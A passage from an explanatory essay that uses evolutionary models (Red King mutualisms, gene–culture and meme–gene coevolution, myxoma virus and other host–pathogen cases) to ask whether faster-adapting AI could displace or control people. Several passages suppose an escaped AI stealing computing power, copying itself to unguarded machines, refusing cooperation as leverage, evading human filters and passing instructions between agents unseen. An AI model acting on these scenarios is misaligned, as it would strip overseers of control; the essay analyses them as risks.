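Frean and Abraham also assume that symbionts cannot leave. They compare a host to an employer, whose workers may put up with poor pay if looking for another job is risky but will leave if it is not. Hosts therefore benefit if they can make leaving difficult, which may be part of why bean plants wall bacteria into root nodules. A very stingy host might also support fewer symbionts, which would limit how little it could give. But if new hosts inherited symbionts that already cooperated, hosts could probably be even stingier.

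### How easily the advantage disappears

The slow side's advantage in the nest game depends on two individuals meeting at a time. Gokhale and Traulsen let each individual meet several members of the other species, any one of which can do the whole job. The more partners an individual has, the likelier it is that one of them will do the work, so selfishness starts to pay when far fewer of them are generous. If the speed difference is very large, the share of starting points that favour the slow side is equal to this threshold:

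| Partners each individual meets | Generous share above which selfishness pays | Side that does better |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | Slow |
| 2 | 44% | Fast |
| 4 | 26% | Fast |
| 19 | 6% | Fast |

Gokhale and Traulsen also simulated a species that evolves eight times as fast as its partner. The faster species did worse than the slower one when individuals met in pairs, but did better from most starting points when each individual met 19 partners. Wolfram Demonstrations Project's *Mutualism and Evolutionary Multiplayer Games*, an interactive version of the model, shows the same reversal with four partners. With many partners, evolution favors selfishness in both species from most starting points, and the faster species becomes selfish first.

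The slow side does not always have the advantage in pairs either. The outcome depends on *k*, the payoff each partner earns if both are generous, which is 1.5 in the nest game. If the speed gap is very large, the slow species gets the better deal from a share 1/(3 − *k*) of starting points. That share is less than half if *k* is below 1, and only 40 per cent if *k* is 0.5. Payoffs this low can occur when partners need to do different jobs. For example, if two species produce the same nutrient and neither produces the one they both lack, they gain little from both being generous.

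*The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects in mutualisms* (Gao, Li and Wang, 2015) found that rewards can restore the slow side's advantage in groups. The model gave cooperative individuals a bonus that depended on how many others cooperated. The faster species got more without the bonus, but the slower one got more once the bonus was large enough, because generosity remained worthwhile even when many partners were already generous.

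The number of partners on each side also matters. Gao and colleagues find that the host gets more when one slow host deals with many fast symbionts, as a fig does with the wasps that pollinate it. The fast side gets more when each host has many symbionts and each symbiont has many hosts, as with some plants and root fungi. Relations between people and AI are usually closer to the second pattern, because a widely used AI model serves millions of people, many of whom use several models. That counts against applying the pairwise result to people and AI, although neither coevolution model was built to represent AI.

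Veller and colleagues examined where the speed comes from. Bergstrom and Lachmann had assumed infinite populations without mutation, in which evolution stops once it reaches an equilibrium. In a finite population, chance occasionally carries an unhelpful mutation through the whole species, and the pair can move to the other equilibrium. The table shows which side does better over the first 50 generations or so (short run) and after evolution has had time to move back and forth between equilibria (long run):

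| What makes one side faster | *k* = 0.5, short run | *k* = 0.5, long run | *k* = 1.5, short run | *k* = 1.5, long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter generations | Fast | Neither | Slow | Neither |
| More mutation | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Stronger selection | Fast | Slow | Slow | Fast |
| Larger population | Fast | Slow | Slow | Fast |

Shorter generations have almost no effect in the long run because the faster side is usually the one that moves the pair into an equilibrium and usually also the one that moves it out again. By contrast, small differences in the strength of selection have large effects. In populations of 100 with a *k* of 1.5, raising the strength of selection on one side from 0.15 to 0.16 increased the ratio of time spent in its preferred equilibrium to time spent in the other by 35 per cent. Varying generation times and mutation rates across ten orders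 of magnitude made less difference. In antagonistic games, shorter generations, higher mutation rates and stronger selection all help a side in the long run.

For the small populations in the simulations, the long run begins after roughly 1,000 to 10,000 generations. When both populations are large and under strong selection, it takes so long to arrive that only the short run matters. The short-run results are therefore probably the better guide to the next few decades of AI. They can favour either side, so a high generation ratio alone does not show who will gain more from a mutualism.

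### Partners that merge

Two partners may also become so dependent on each other that they stop being separate individuals. The complex cells of animals and plants descend from a partnership between two microbes, an archaeon and a bacterium. The bacterium evolved into the mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy. They have lost most of their genes, and the nucleus, which descends from the archaeon, controls them.

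Rainey and Hochberg (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, argue that people and AI could merge in a similar way, so that selection acts on the combination instead of on each separately. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), they imagine a future in which people provide reproduction and energy while AI serves as the information centre. They point to early signs such as AI's influence on how people choose partners and careers, and people's growing reliance on it for memory and decisions.

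Selection could act on human–AI combinations only if the combinations themselves varied, reproduced and passed on their traits. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, considers three ways this might happen. AI systems that do not reproduce could become permanent infrastructure that affects which people have children, though the combination would still not reproduce as a unit. AI lineages that reproduce by themselves could enter a partnership with people, as the two microbes did. Or parents could pass AI systems on to their children. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, proposes a simple mechanism for this last route, in which each child receives a device with algorithms copied from the parents' devices.

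AI's rapid improvement makes it less plausible that families would hand models down. At the present pace, dozens of model generations could pass before a child who received an AI device had children. Families might pass on data and settings instead. But if most of them relied on the same few models, their combinations of model, data and settings would not differ much, and selection would have little variation to act on.

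Businesses might make this transition sooner. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* points out that firms vary and compete but do not normally reproduce. If an AI system contained a firm's routines, knowledge and training methods, its owners could copy it to a new site and recruit new staff, and the new firm would resemble the original. Competition would then favour the combinations of firm and AI that copied themselves most reliably, and firms would tend to keep workers who complied with the AI's decisions.

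People could become like mitochondria, which are essential and extremely numerous but subordinate. They would lose control without going extinct. Rainey says that having created AI would not protect people, because selection would act on the combination of people and AI regardless of where its parts came from. Control would tend to go to the part best placed to coordinate the whole, which might not be the faster one.

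Rainey calls the analysis speculative, and *When does a tool become part of an individual?*, from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, aims to clarify how anyone could recognise such a transition. Hochberg says a merger would not necessarily be threatening, because in many earlier transitions the parts lost their autonomy but formed more complex and stable kinds of life. If people care about making their own decisions, though, the stability of the whole would do little to make up for their loss of control. It is also unclear whether the whole would have interests of its own. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, argues that a human–AI combination could have some properties of an evolutionary individual and still need further organisation to count as a single thinking individual.

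### When people could gain from being slow

People could get the slow partner's larger share only if both sides benefited from the relationship. AI systems benefit in the evolutionary sense when people give them computing power and build new versions of them. An escaped system that steals computing power need not offer anything in return, so its relationship with people is antagonistic and its faster adaptation is an advantage. The same product can also help people in one way and harm them in another, as when a chatbot does useful work but keeps lonely users online longer than is good for them.

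People would also need to reward each system according to what it contributes. A company does this when it drops a model that performs badly. This is much harder when nobody can tell which of hundreds of cooperating agents did the work, or when a system's faults go unnoticed. Lo and Zhao's model of coexistence depends on the same condition. The threat to withdraw support must also be credible. A hospital that can no longer run without its AI system cannot easily threaten to switch it off.

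Finally, the fast side must have no better alternative. An AI developer that dislikes one country's terms may be able to move to another, and a system that can copy itself to unguarded machines does not need its owner's computing power. Controls on copying and on access to chips would confine AI systems much as a root nodule confines its bacteria. These controls would have to cover most of the places where a system could run, because one generous or careless host might be enough to give it an alternative.

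Even if these conditions hold, people will not always be the slower side. *The Cultural Red Queen and the Cultural Red King*, a book chapter, describes a cultural Red King effect between majorities and minorities. If a minority is a tenth of the population and people meet at random, minority members have nine tenths of their encounters with the majority, while majority members have only a tenth of theirs with the minority. The minority therefore learns to deal with the majority sooner than the majority learns to deal with it, and often ends up with worse terms. Something similar could happen between users and AI companies. Users can change their habits within days, while a released model may stay the same for months, so users may get used to a company's terms before the company has any reason to improve them.

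The fast partners in these models also have no foresight. A symbiont population evolves towards full cooperation because each small step gives it slightly higher fitness than the last, even though it ends up with almost nothing. An AI developer, or an AI agent capable of planning, could foresee this outcome and refuse to cooperate until the terms improved. People can also plan, so they can hold out for better terms without being slow to adapt. A law that is hard to repeal can stop a government from giving way, as slow evolution does for the slow partner, provided that AI developers expect the government to enforce it.

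## Genes and culture as slow and fast inheritance in one species

The coevolution models describe two separate species, but slow and fast adaptation also occur together within our own. People inherit genes from two parents and learn culture from the many people around them, and culture usually changes faster. If faster adaptation were enough to cause displacement, culture should have displaced genes long ago, so their history is a useful test of the claim.

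### Two kinds of inheritance

Researchers call the inheritance of both genes and culture dual inheritance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007) gives a typical definition of culture, from Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd: information that affects behaviour and that people acquire from others through teaching, imitation or other social learning. Languages, cake recipes and methods of building canoes are all culture in this sense.

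Genes pass only from parents to children, so a useful mutation needs many generations to become common. People also learn from teachers, neighbours and friends, so a new practice can spread like an infection. They can improve what they learn before passing it on, which makes culture Lamarckian in Lo and Zhao's terms.

Waring and Wood, in *Cultural inheritance is driving a major transition in human evolution*, compare the two systems using an equation from plant and animal breeding:

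change per year = *h*²*S*/*G*

*S* is how far the individuals that reproduce, or that others copy, differ from the average. *h*² is the share of that difference that reappears in the next generation, and *G* is the length of a generation in years. A cultural generation is the time between learning something and passing it on, which can be seconds. Suppose hunters copy arrowheads that are 4 millimetres longer than average, and the copies keep half the difference. If the hunters make new arrowheads every year, the average length grows by 2 millimetres a year. With the same values of *h*² and *S*, the average length of a bone in a species with 25-year generations would grow by only 0.08 millimetres a year.

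People copy one another much less accurately than cells copy genes, but a culture can still be stable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a model in which individuals copy badly but tend to adopt whatever is most common. Their errors then have little effect on the population.

### How much faster culture changes

*The Pace of Cultural Evolution* (Perreault, 2012) compares 573 rates of change in archaeological objects with 503 rates of change in the bodies of living and fossil animals. The cultural measurements include the length of arrowheads, the thickness of pots and the size of houses. Measured rates of both kinds are lower over longer periods, partly because increases and decreases cancel out, so the two have to be compared over equal periods. On that basis, artefacts change faster than animal bodies, and the gap widens with time. Over one year, a typical animal trait changes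 by about 1.5 per cent and a typical artefact by about 2.2 per cent. Over 1,000 years, the figures are about 6 per cent and 42 per cent.

In 2020, Ben Lambert, Armand Leroi and colleagues found a smaller difference. According to Scientific American's *Pop Culture’s Rate of Change May Mirror Organic Evolution*, the team tracked traits such as loud guitars and engine power over about 50 years, using about 17,000 American hit songs, 170,000 medical articles, 2,200 car models and 2,200 nineteenth-century novels. On average, these traits changed at roughly the same pace as the bodies of Darwin's finches and other well-studied wild animals. Fashions changed, but they often returned to where they had started.

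The choice of animals explains part of the disagreement. Biologists had studied these species, which have generations of about a year, because they hoped to see evolution happen within decades. In Inside Science's *Which Evolves Faster, Culture or Biology?* (2020), Perreault objects that the proper comparison is with a species whose generations are as long as ours. If culture changes 1.5 times as fast per year as an animal with one-year generations, it changes 30 times as fast per generation, taking a human generation as 20 years. Leroi replies that a pop song also has a generation of about a year, the time it takes other musicians to write and release songs inspired by it. But he agrees that even the slowest cultural objects in the study evolve faster than human biology.

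Both studies probably underestimate the fastest cultural change. Lambert and colleagues had no data on computers or phones, which Leroi expects to evolve very fast. Perreault left out cases in which a new population might have replaced an old one, which may include some of the fastest changes. More importantly for the argument about AI, both studies measure how much things change, whereas adapting faster means improving faster. Pots may get thicker because potters have found that thick pots last longer, or only because thick pots are in fashion.

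### Whether genes control culture

The best-known argument that genes keep control of culture comes from the biologist Edward O. Wilson, who wrote in 1978 that "genes hold culture on a leash". In the rest of the passage, quoted in Metanexus' *Genes and the Adapted Mind*, he says that the leash is very long but that a culture's values will inevitably be constrained by their effects on the human gene pool. *Précis of Genes, Mind, and Culture* (Lumsden and Wilson, 1982) describes how this could work. Genes guide brain development, which makes some ideas and choices easier or more attractive than others. If these biases lead people to harmful practices, people with different biases leave more descendants.

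This correction takes many generations, and a harmful practice can spread much faster. Boyd and Richerson describe one way this can happen in *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985). People without children can still be teachers, priests or celebrities. If putting off having children helps someone reach such a position, pupils and admirers may copy the delay along with that person's other behavior. The practice can then spread even though it is genetically maladaptive, meaning that the people who adopt it leave fewer descendants. It may still suit those people very well.

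The psychologist Susan Blackmore treats units of culture as independent replicators. She calls them memes, a word Richard Dawkins coined in 1976 for information that people copy from one another. She argues that successful memes change which genes do well, a process she calls memetic driving. Once people began to copy useful skills, the best copiers gained status and mates, so genes for larger brains spread. Larger brains could then hold more memes, including harmful ones.

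Few researchers accept the full meme theory. Someone who enjoys a cake may bake a similar one from a recipe they already know, so nothing has copied itself. A person may also come to believe in God through many believers, so the belief has no single line of descent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that one can describe the spread of a scientific theory either as competition between selfish memes or as scientists choosing the better explanation. In the second description, people control their culture, so an idea's success does not by itself show that they have lost control.

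Waring and Wood argue that the balance between genes and culture has shifted in three stages. In the first, culture depended on a slowly evolving ability to learn, so genes constrained it, as in Wilson's image of a leash. In the second, genes and culture improved each other, as when skills favoured larger brains. In the third, which they think humanity has recently entered, culture solves problems before genes can respond. The University of Maine's *Culture is driving a major shift in human evolution, new theory proposes* gives the example of glasses and eye surgery, which correct poor vision that natural selection might otherwise have reduced.

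These solutions also create dependence. Caesarean sections save women who would have died in childbirth, and their daughters are then more likely to need the operation, so later generations rely more on hospitals. Waring and Wood propose to measure the shift from genes to culture by the share of human differences that culture explains. They have not yet measured this across human traits, and they accept that genes still have a very large influence. Their evidence for culture's speed is stronger than their evidence for how much it has replaced genetic influence.

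### A model of genes and memes

Bull, Holland and Blackmore (2000), in *On Meme-Gene Coevolution*, used a computer model to study what happens to a slow inheritance system when a coupled one speeds up. It works as follows:

1. The genes are a string of 64 elements, each in one of two states, and the memes are another such string. One string represents a whole population because the model treats all its members as identical.
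2. Each element contributes between 0 and 1 to its population's fitness. The contribution depends on the element's own state, on *K* other elements in the same string and on *C* elements in the other string. The program assigns a random value to every combination.
3. A population's fitness is the average of its 64 contributions.
4. In each generation, a population changes one random element and keeps the change if its own fitness rises.
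5. The memes go through *T* generations for every generation of the genes.

*C* is the coupling between the two populations. If *C* is 5, one change in the memes alters an average of five contributions to the genes' fitness. A gene that was contributing 0.98 might then contribute 0.03. New values average 0.5, so these changes tend to harm genes that have reached a fitness of, say, 0.7. The harm is a side effect of changes that benefit the memes, and the model doesn't reward memes for causing it.

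When coupling is weak, with *C* no higher than about 2, the speed of the memes makes no significant difference to either side. With stronger coupling, the simulations produced these results after 5,000 gene generations:

| Speed of memes relative to genes | Effect on genes | Effect on memes |
|---|---|---|
| Less than a thirtieth | None | No benefit from speeding up |
| A thirtieth to a tenth | Growing harm | No benefit from speeding up |
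| A tenth to 10 times | Growing harm | Growing benefit |
| 10 to 30 times | Adaptation effectively stops | Growing benefit |
| More than 30 times | Adaptation effectively stops | No further benefit |

Culture benefits because it can adjust many times before the genes change again, so the genes are almost a fixed environment for it. A genetic improvement that worked in one generation may be useless by the next because culture has changed. At the highest levels of coupling, the genes end up with a fitness of about 0.5, no better than a random string.

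Most of the damage to the genes occurs at modest differences in speed, and it begins while they are still changing faster than the memes. Once the memes are ten times faster, further speed does little more harm to the genes. Generations of AI models already outnumber human generations by more than ten to one. If people and AI resembled this model, what happened to people would depend much more on how tightly their lives were coupled to AI than on whether AI changed 50 or 5,000 times as fast. A school that designs its exams around what current AI systems can do has to redesign them whenever the systems improve, while a school that holds its exams on paper in a supervised hall has to change much less.

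The model does not include population size, so the genes cannot decline in number or go extinct. They lose the ability to improve their own situation, which most closely resembles loss of control. The model also leaves out any lasting common interest between genes and culture, such as the one that lets a slower-evolving partner benefit from the Red King effect.

### Letting the slow side reject changes

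Blackmore had suggested that brains work partly like immune systems, by rejecting harmful ideas. Bull and colleagues then added a similar genetic filter to their model. When a change would benefit the memes but lower the genes' fitness, the filter blocks it with probability *β*. If *β* is zero, the model works as before.

A filter that blocks harmful changes more than about 70 per cent of the time gives the genes a lasting benefit. At the highest rates, their fitness is close to its level under very weak coupling. A mediocre filter helps much less when the memes are fast. For example, if the memes produce one harmful change per gene generation, a filter that blocks half of them lets one through every two generations. If the memes produce 20, the same filter lets ten through every generation.

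Müller, Steels and Szathmáry claim that people need absolute control over AI reproduction, but in this model an imperfect filter gives enough protection. However, the three researchers fear that AI will get better at evading such filters, which the memes in the model cannot do. Strong filtering also almost stops the memes from evolving. Similarly, if people rejected every new AI system that disrupted something they cared about, they would lose many of AI's benefits.

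### How the result changes in other settings

Later work by Larry Bull shows that the genes' collapse does not always happen. *On the Baldwin Effect under Coevolution* (Bull, 2020) describes a similar model with strings of 20 and 100 elements. With 100 elements and *C* above 1, a faster partner again harmed the slow side. With 20 elements, the partner's speed had no notable effect at any level of coupling tested. Bull suggests in related work that more complex organisms are more sensitive to coupling, but nobody knows which string length best represents a human society.

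In the same study, one side could also learn. After each mutation, an individual tried further random changes during its life, and selection acted on the average of its inherited and learned fitness. Only the inherited version passed to the next generation. With 100 elements, strong coupling and many interactions within each string, a slow population that learned more did better, typically by enough to cancel the harm from its fast partner. In many other settings with 100 elements, learning did not help or even lowered fitness. People's ability to learn might therefore protect them from faster partners, but the model does not guarantee that it will.

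In *Sex and Coevolution*, Bull (2019) found that a slower species can gain from its partner's speed. This happened in a few combinations of *K* and *C* when both species reproduced sexually and their strings had 20 elements. With 100 elements, the slower species lost, often more than an asexual species did. Because all these models assign fitness values at random, they are better at showing which conditions matter than at predicting what will happen to any real pair.

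### Milk and the genes that followed it

Most mammals, including most people, make much less lactase after early childhood. Lactase is the enzyme that digests lactose, the sugar in milk. Without it, drinking milk can cause cramps and diarrhoea. Genetic variants that keep adults producing lactase, a trait called lactase persistence, have become common in several parts of the world where people have long kept dairy animals. Dairying spread first as a cultural practice, and it gave these variants an advantage they would not otherwise have had.

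Genes take a long time to follow culture in this way. If people with a variant leave 5 per cent more descendants than others each generation, the variant takes about 94 generations, or roughly 2,500 years, to spread from 1 per cent of the population to half. Herders could learn to milk a cow in a few days. They also learned to make cheese and yoghurt, which contain less lactose than fresh milk and so reduced the need for a genetic change. *The reach of gene–culture coevolution in animals* explains that learning usually slows genetic evolution in stable environments because it reduces the differences between individuals with different genes.

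Dairying shows that a faster system can change a slower one without harming it. But lactase persistence could spread only because people kept dairy animals for thousands of years. *The Role of Canalization and Plasticity in the Evolution of Musical Creativity* notes that a cultural environment has to last for many generations to cause genetic selection. AI systems change too quickly for human genes to adapt to any particular one. Waring and Wood point out that even industrial dairying has spread faster than lactase persistence in some populations, which now rely on lactase pills and non-dairy foods.

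### Falling birth rates

Birth rates have fallen almost everywhere as countries have become richer, a change demographers call the demographic transition. The world average was about five children per woman in the early 1960s and is now a little over two. In many countries it is well below 2.1, roughly the level at which each generation replaces itself. If women have 1.4 children each and nobody moves in or out, each generation is a third smaller than the one before, and after three generations the population is 30 per cent of its original size. This is displacement in the sense that numbers decline, and it is happening while food is plentiful and medicine is better than ever.

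Boyd and Richerson's mechanism offers one explanation for smaller families. Modern societies give influence to people who spend years in education and work. Those people tend to have fewer children, and others copy their ambitions. Children also spend more time learning from teachers, friends and the media, and less from parents who valued large families. But people also have fewer children because most children now survive, contraception works, housing is expensive, and women have more opportunities outside the home. Culture plays a part in all of these, but not always because people imitate successful people.

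Whatever the exact mix of causes, faster cultural change has overridden a strong genetic interest in reproduction. Natural selection gave people a desire for sex and affection for their children, which led to large families before reliable contraception. Culture separated sex from reproduction within a few generations, far too quickly for genetic evolution to keep up.

This decline could eventually reverse. *Hail Richerson & Boyd*, a post on the Overcoming Bias blog, criticises Richerson and Boyd for paying little attention to the future effects of the fertility fall and to the exceptional Anabaptists, the Christian groups that include the Amish. Amish communities in North America have been doubling about every 20 years. A group that grew at that rate for a century would become 32 times as large. But it would have to maintain its customs and retain most of its children as members, and if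 it succeeded, fertility would have recovered mainly because one culture had replaced another, with little contribution from genes.

The fertility decline is also not necessarily a loss for the people involved. Genes have no feelings, and a couple who want one child are no worse off for having one instead of six, even though six would spread their genes further. Displacement by AI would be different because humans would be the side that adapts more slowly, and they care what happens to them. The decline is a warning that one system can reduce another's numbers by changing what the other's members want and do, without attacking them or competing for their food. AI companions that people preferred to human partners could lower birth rates in this way.

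### What culture needs from people

Genes have survived alongside culture because culture depended on the bodies and minds that genes help to build. Waring and Wood describe cultural memory as patterns of connections in people's brains, which learners have to rebuild by watching, practising and asking questions. Books also hold information, but until recently only people could read them and act on the contents, so a culture whose practices killed everyone who carried it would have ended too.

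This need protects humanity as a whole better than it protects particular groups. The Shakers, an American Christian sect, forbade members to have children, but grew to several thousand in the nineteenth century by converting adults and taking in orphans. Only a handful remain. A practice that prevents reproduction can spread for a long time if other people keep having children who can be recruited.

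Culture also has to appeal to human beings. A song spreads because people like to hear it, and a law lasts because enough people obey or enforce it. Everyone who passes culture on therefore filters it through human tastes and needs, though this filter often fails. AI systems learned much of what they know from human culture, and their developers train them to behave in ways that people want. But software agents can exchange code and instructions that no person reads, so what spreads among them does not have to pass through a human mind.

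AI still needs people to build, power and repair it, as machines did in Butler's day. Unlike culture, it does not need people to remember what it has learned. A new copy of a model needs a computer, which a factory can build much faster than parents can raise a child. If machines also learned to do the physical work, AI could stop needing people at all, which culture never could. The survival of genes is good evidence that a slow system can outlast a much faster one that cannot exist without it, but it is little evidence about a faster system that can.

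AI could also end culture's dependence on people. Systems that read books, follow the instructions in them and write new books can already sustain and change some human practices. With enough automation, a language, a science or a company could continue after everyone who understood it had died.

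## Experiments and field studies of fast pathogens and slow hosts

Pathogens depend on their hosts, as culture has depended on people, but they harm their hosts as they multiply. They also have far shorter generations. A bacterium that divides only once a day goes through about 10,000 generations in one human generation, and many divide more often. This ratio is far higher than the one between AI models and people, yet whales, oaks and people have survived their pathogens.

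The survival of these species is weaker evidence than it looks, because the species that disease wiped out are missing from the sample. Laboratory experiments and well-documented epidemics are better evidence, because biologists could watch both host and pathogen change and record the cases where the host died out.

### A fast lineage inside a slow one

People and other vertebrates have an adaptive immune system, which evolves new defences within a single lifetime. One part of it works like this:

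1. Developing B cells, the white blood cells that make antibodies, cut and rejoin gene segments at random. Almost every new cell therefore has a different receptor, and the body holds many millions of kinds before it meets a particular germ.
2. When a germ arrives, the few cells whose receptors stick to it start to multiply.
3. As they divide, their receptor genes mutate roughly a million times as fast as ordinary genes.
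4. The mutants compete for pieces of the germ and for signals from helper cells. Those that bind best keep dividing, and most of the others die.
5. Some of the winners become memory cells, which can last for decades.

This process meets all three of Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. A person's inherited genes stay the same throughout a two-week infection, but the B cells can go through 20 or more generations. The pathogen and the B cells therefore both evolve quickly, and the length of a human generation hardly affects the contest between them. Children inherit the ability to repeat this process but not the receptors it selected, though a mother's antibodies protect her baby for some months.

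The body also has to control its own fast lineage, the immune cells. It removes most of those that attack its own tissue, but when this fails, it can develop an autoimmune disease such as type 1 diabetes. A B cell that escapes the limits on its growth can cause lymphoma.

Some pathogens outpace the immune system. HIV changes so quickly that antibodies keep falling behind, and it destroys the helper cells that the immune system relies on. Without treatment, most infected people die, typically about ten years after infection. Plants and insects survive without this kind of adaptive immune system, so something else must explain their survival.

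### Sex and variety among hosts

Part of the explanation is that hosts differ. Brockhurst and colleagues explain that parasites tend to adapt to the most common hosts, which gives unusual hosts an advantage. In small populations that breed slowly, a useful mutation may not arise in time, so these hosts depend mainly on existing differences. Sex keeps recombining those differences, so offspring differ from both parents.

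Morran, Schmidt and colleagues (2011), in *Running with the Red Queen: Host-parasite coevolution selects for biparental sex*, tested this with *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a tiny worm that can either fertilise itself or mate. Its enemy was a bacterium that can kill it within 24 hours of being eaten. The team bred some worms that could only self-fertilise and others that could only mate, and kept a third, wild-type group that could do both. Some populations never met the bacterium. Others met the same unchanging strain in every generation, or a strain that evolved alongside them. The experiment ran for 30 worm generations, with five populations for each combination, and these numbers died out:

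| Worms | No bacterium | Unchanging bacterium | Coevolving bacterium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-fertilising only | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Either method | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Mating only | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

All five extinctions happened within 20 generations. In the self-fertilising populations that lasted long enough to test, the death rate from infection more than tripled in ten generations. The bacteria also became more infectious in the other two groups, but those worms evolved better defences. Among worms that could either mate or self-fertilise, the mating rate rose from 20 per cent to over 70 per cent in eight generations. It later fell back, except where the bacterium kept evolving.

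This experiment is about as close as biology comes to a controlled test of the claim that the faster adapter wins. The bacteria had to evolve to cause extinction, since the unchanging strain eliminated no worm populations, but their evolution wasn't enough, since worms that could mate survived the same treatment. The experiment was also unusually hard on the hosts because the researchers took the next generation of bacteria only from worms that had died within a day. This selected for killing and removed any advantage the bacteria might have gained from leaving worms alive.

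In one experiment, less dangerous parasites did not keep worms mating. Mating puts worms at a reproductive disadvantage because males bear no young, so self-fertilisation normally spreads when it is available. Slowinski, Cho and colleagues (2023), in *High parasite virulence necessary for the maintenance of host outcrossing*, added 50 worms that could self-fertilise to populations of 950 that could not, and followed them for 24 generations. Self-fertilisation stayed rare only where the bacteria were both coevolving and highly virulent (very harmful to their hosts). With milder strains, the worms gave up mating, even though it would have protected them against a more virulent strain.

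Sex can also help hosts resist fast-evolving parasites within a single year. Auld, Tinkler and Tinsley (2016, *Sex as a strategy against rapidly evolving parasites*) raised sexual and asexual offspring from wild water fleas. They exposed both kinds to a parasite from the same population, collected either that year or a year later. The later parasites had adapted to the asexual offspring but not to the sexual ones, which were twice as resistant.

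Populations can lose their genetic variety, however. In *Lotka–Volterra dynamics kills the Red Queen*, Gokhale, Papkou and colleagues (2013) simulated two types of host and two types of parasite, with each parasite able to infect only one of the hosts. When population sizes stayed constant, larger populations kept all their types for far longer. When hosts and parasites repeatedly boomed and crashed, types disappeared quickly, and a large average population gave little protection. Mutation or recombination can bring lost types back, as Schenk, Schulenburg and Traulsen (2020) point out in *How long do Red Queen dynamics survive under genetic drift?*, but this may take a long time in a species that breeds slowly.

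### Rabbits and the myxoma virus

In 1950 Australian scientists released the myxoma virus to control European rabbits, a serious pest. In the tapeti, a South American forest rabbit, the virus causes little more than a growth on the skin. European rabbits had not evolved with the virus. *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses* (Kerr, Liu and colleagues, 2015) puts the original death rate as high as 99.8 per cent of infected rabbits. Mosquitoes spread the virus from sores on sick rabbits, and within a few months it had killed tens of millions, perhaps hundreds of millions.

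Less lethal strains took over within two years, even though people went on releasing the lethal one, as *Evolutionary History and Attenuation of Myxoma Virus on Two Continents* (2012) recounts. The usual explanation is the virulence trade-off. How well a pathogen spreads depends on two quantities:

new infections per host = new infections per day × days infectious

A virus that multiplies faster may infect more hosts each day, but it also kills sooner. Suppose one strain infects 0.5 rabbits a day and kills in 6 days, causing 3 new infections. A milder strain that infects 0.4 a day for 15 days causes 6. A very mild strain, suppressed by the immune system, infects 0.1 a day for 20 days and causes only 2, so the strain in the middle spreads best.

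The real virus behaved much like this. Researchers graded samples by their effect on laboratory rabbits, which belong to the same species but had not evolved resistance:

| Grade | Infected rabbits killed | Average survival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than 99% | Up to 13 days |
| 2 | 95–99% | 14–16 days |
| 3 | 70–95% | 17–28 days |
| 4 | 50–70% | 29–50 days |
| 5 | Fewer than 50% | Not measured |

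Mosquitoes spread grade 4 best among laboratory rabbits. In the wild, grade 3 was the most common for the next 30 years, probably because wild rabbits were becoming resistant and a virus had to be harsher to persist in them. Even the milder strains killed most of the rabbits they infected. Fleas also carry the virus, and Kerr, Liu and colleagues report that in tests with them, the best sources of infection were rabbits that stayed ill for several weeks and then died. Rabbits that recovered passed on little virus, so the trade-off does not favour recovery.

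The rabbits also adapted quickly. At Lake Urana in New South Wales, one test strain killed 90 per cent of rabbits at first and only 26 per cent after seven yearly epidemics, or about seven rabbit generations. Cooke, Taggart and Patel (2023), in *Quantifying resistance to myxomatosis in wild rabbits produces novel evolutionary insights*, estimate that resistance rose by 0.21 to 0.26 standard deviations per generation in the first ten years. That is more than twice the rate that Kopp and Matuszewski think most populations can sustain. The rabbits sustained this rate because a female can have four or five litters a year and the few survivors had plenty of food. This was evolutionary rescue, in which a shrinking population adapts before it disappears.

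In Britain the virus killed about 99 per cent of wild rabbits, yet resistance evolved more slowly. Fleas were the main carriers there, and flea-borne infection may have killed so many of the rabbits it reached that most of the next generation descended from animals that had never caught it. That would have weakened selection for resistance, which is how a deadlier disease can slow its host's adaptation.

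The virus later became more dangerous again, and a rabbit whose ancestors had missed the epidemics would be in about as much danger now as in 1950. *Next step in the ongoing arms race* (Kerr and colleagues, 2017) compared Australian samples from the 1950s and the 1990s. Most of the 1990s samples caused immune collapse in unselected laboratory rabbits, with effects similar to septic shock. In *Divergent Evolutionary Pathways of Myxoma Virus in Australia* (Kerr, Cattadori and colleagues, 2022), three of the first five viruses tested, all collected in 2012, killed every susceptible rabbit within 13 days. Other viruses in that study did less harm to a line of rabbits with some natural resistance.

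Cooke and colleagues doubt that an arms race explains all of this. Resistance rose for about ten years, barely changed for the next ten to fifteen, and rose again after scientists introduced rabbit fleas to Australia. During the pause, many young rabbits survived the disease and then starved because rabbits had become numerous again. The speed at which resistance spread depended on fleas and the supply of grass as well as on the virus.

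Rabbit numbers partly recovered. Barnett and colleagues (2018, *Journal of Applied Ecology*) say that good measurements of the recovery are lacking, but by 1995 night-time spotlight counts had reached 76 rabbits per kilometre in some areas. A second virus then cut rabbit numbers again.

### Frogs and chestnut trees

Amphibians have done much worse against a chytrid fungus, *Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis*. It damages the skin through which they regulate their salts, and many die of heart failure. *Amphibian fungal panzootic causes catastrophic and ongoing loss of biodiversity* (Scheele, Pasmans and colleagues, 2019) links the disease to declines in at least 501 species, 6.5 per cent of all known amphibians. Ninety of these species are confirmed or presumed extinct in the wild, and another 124 have lost more than 90 per cent of their numbers. A related fungus caused one of the 501 declines,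 and *B. dendrobatidis* is involved in the rest.

Recovery has been rare. Of the 292 surviving species with known population trends, 60 show early signs of recovery, usually a small increase in a few populations. After a severe decline, a typical species has less than a one in ten chance of recovering. Large species suffered more, probably because they take longer to mature and cannot replace their dead as quickly. A species' range and the wetness of its habitat also affected the outcome.

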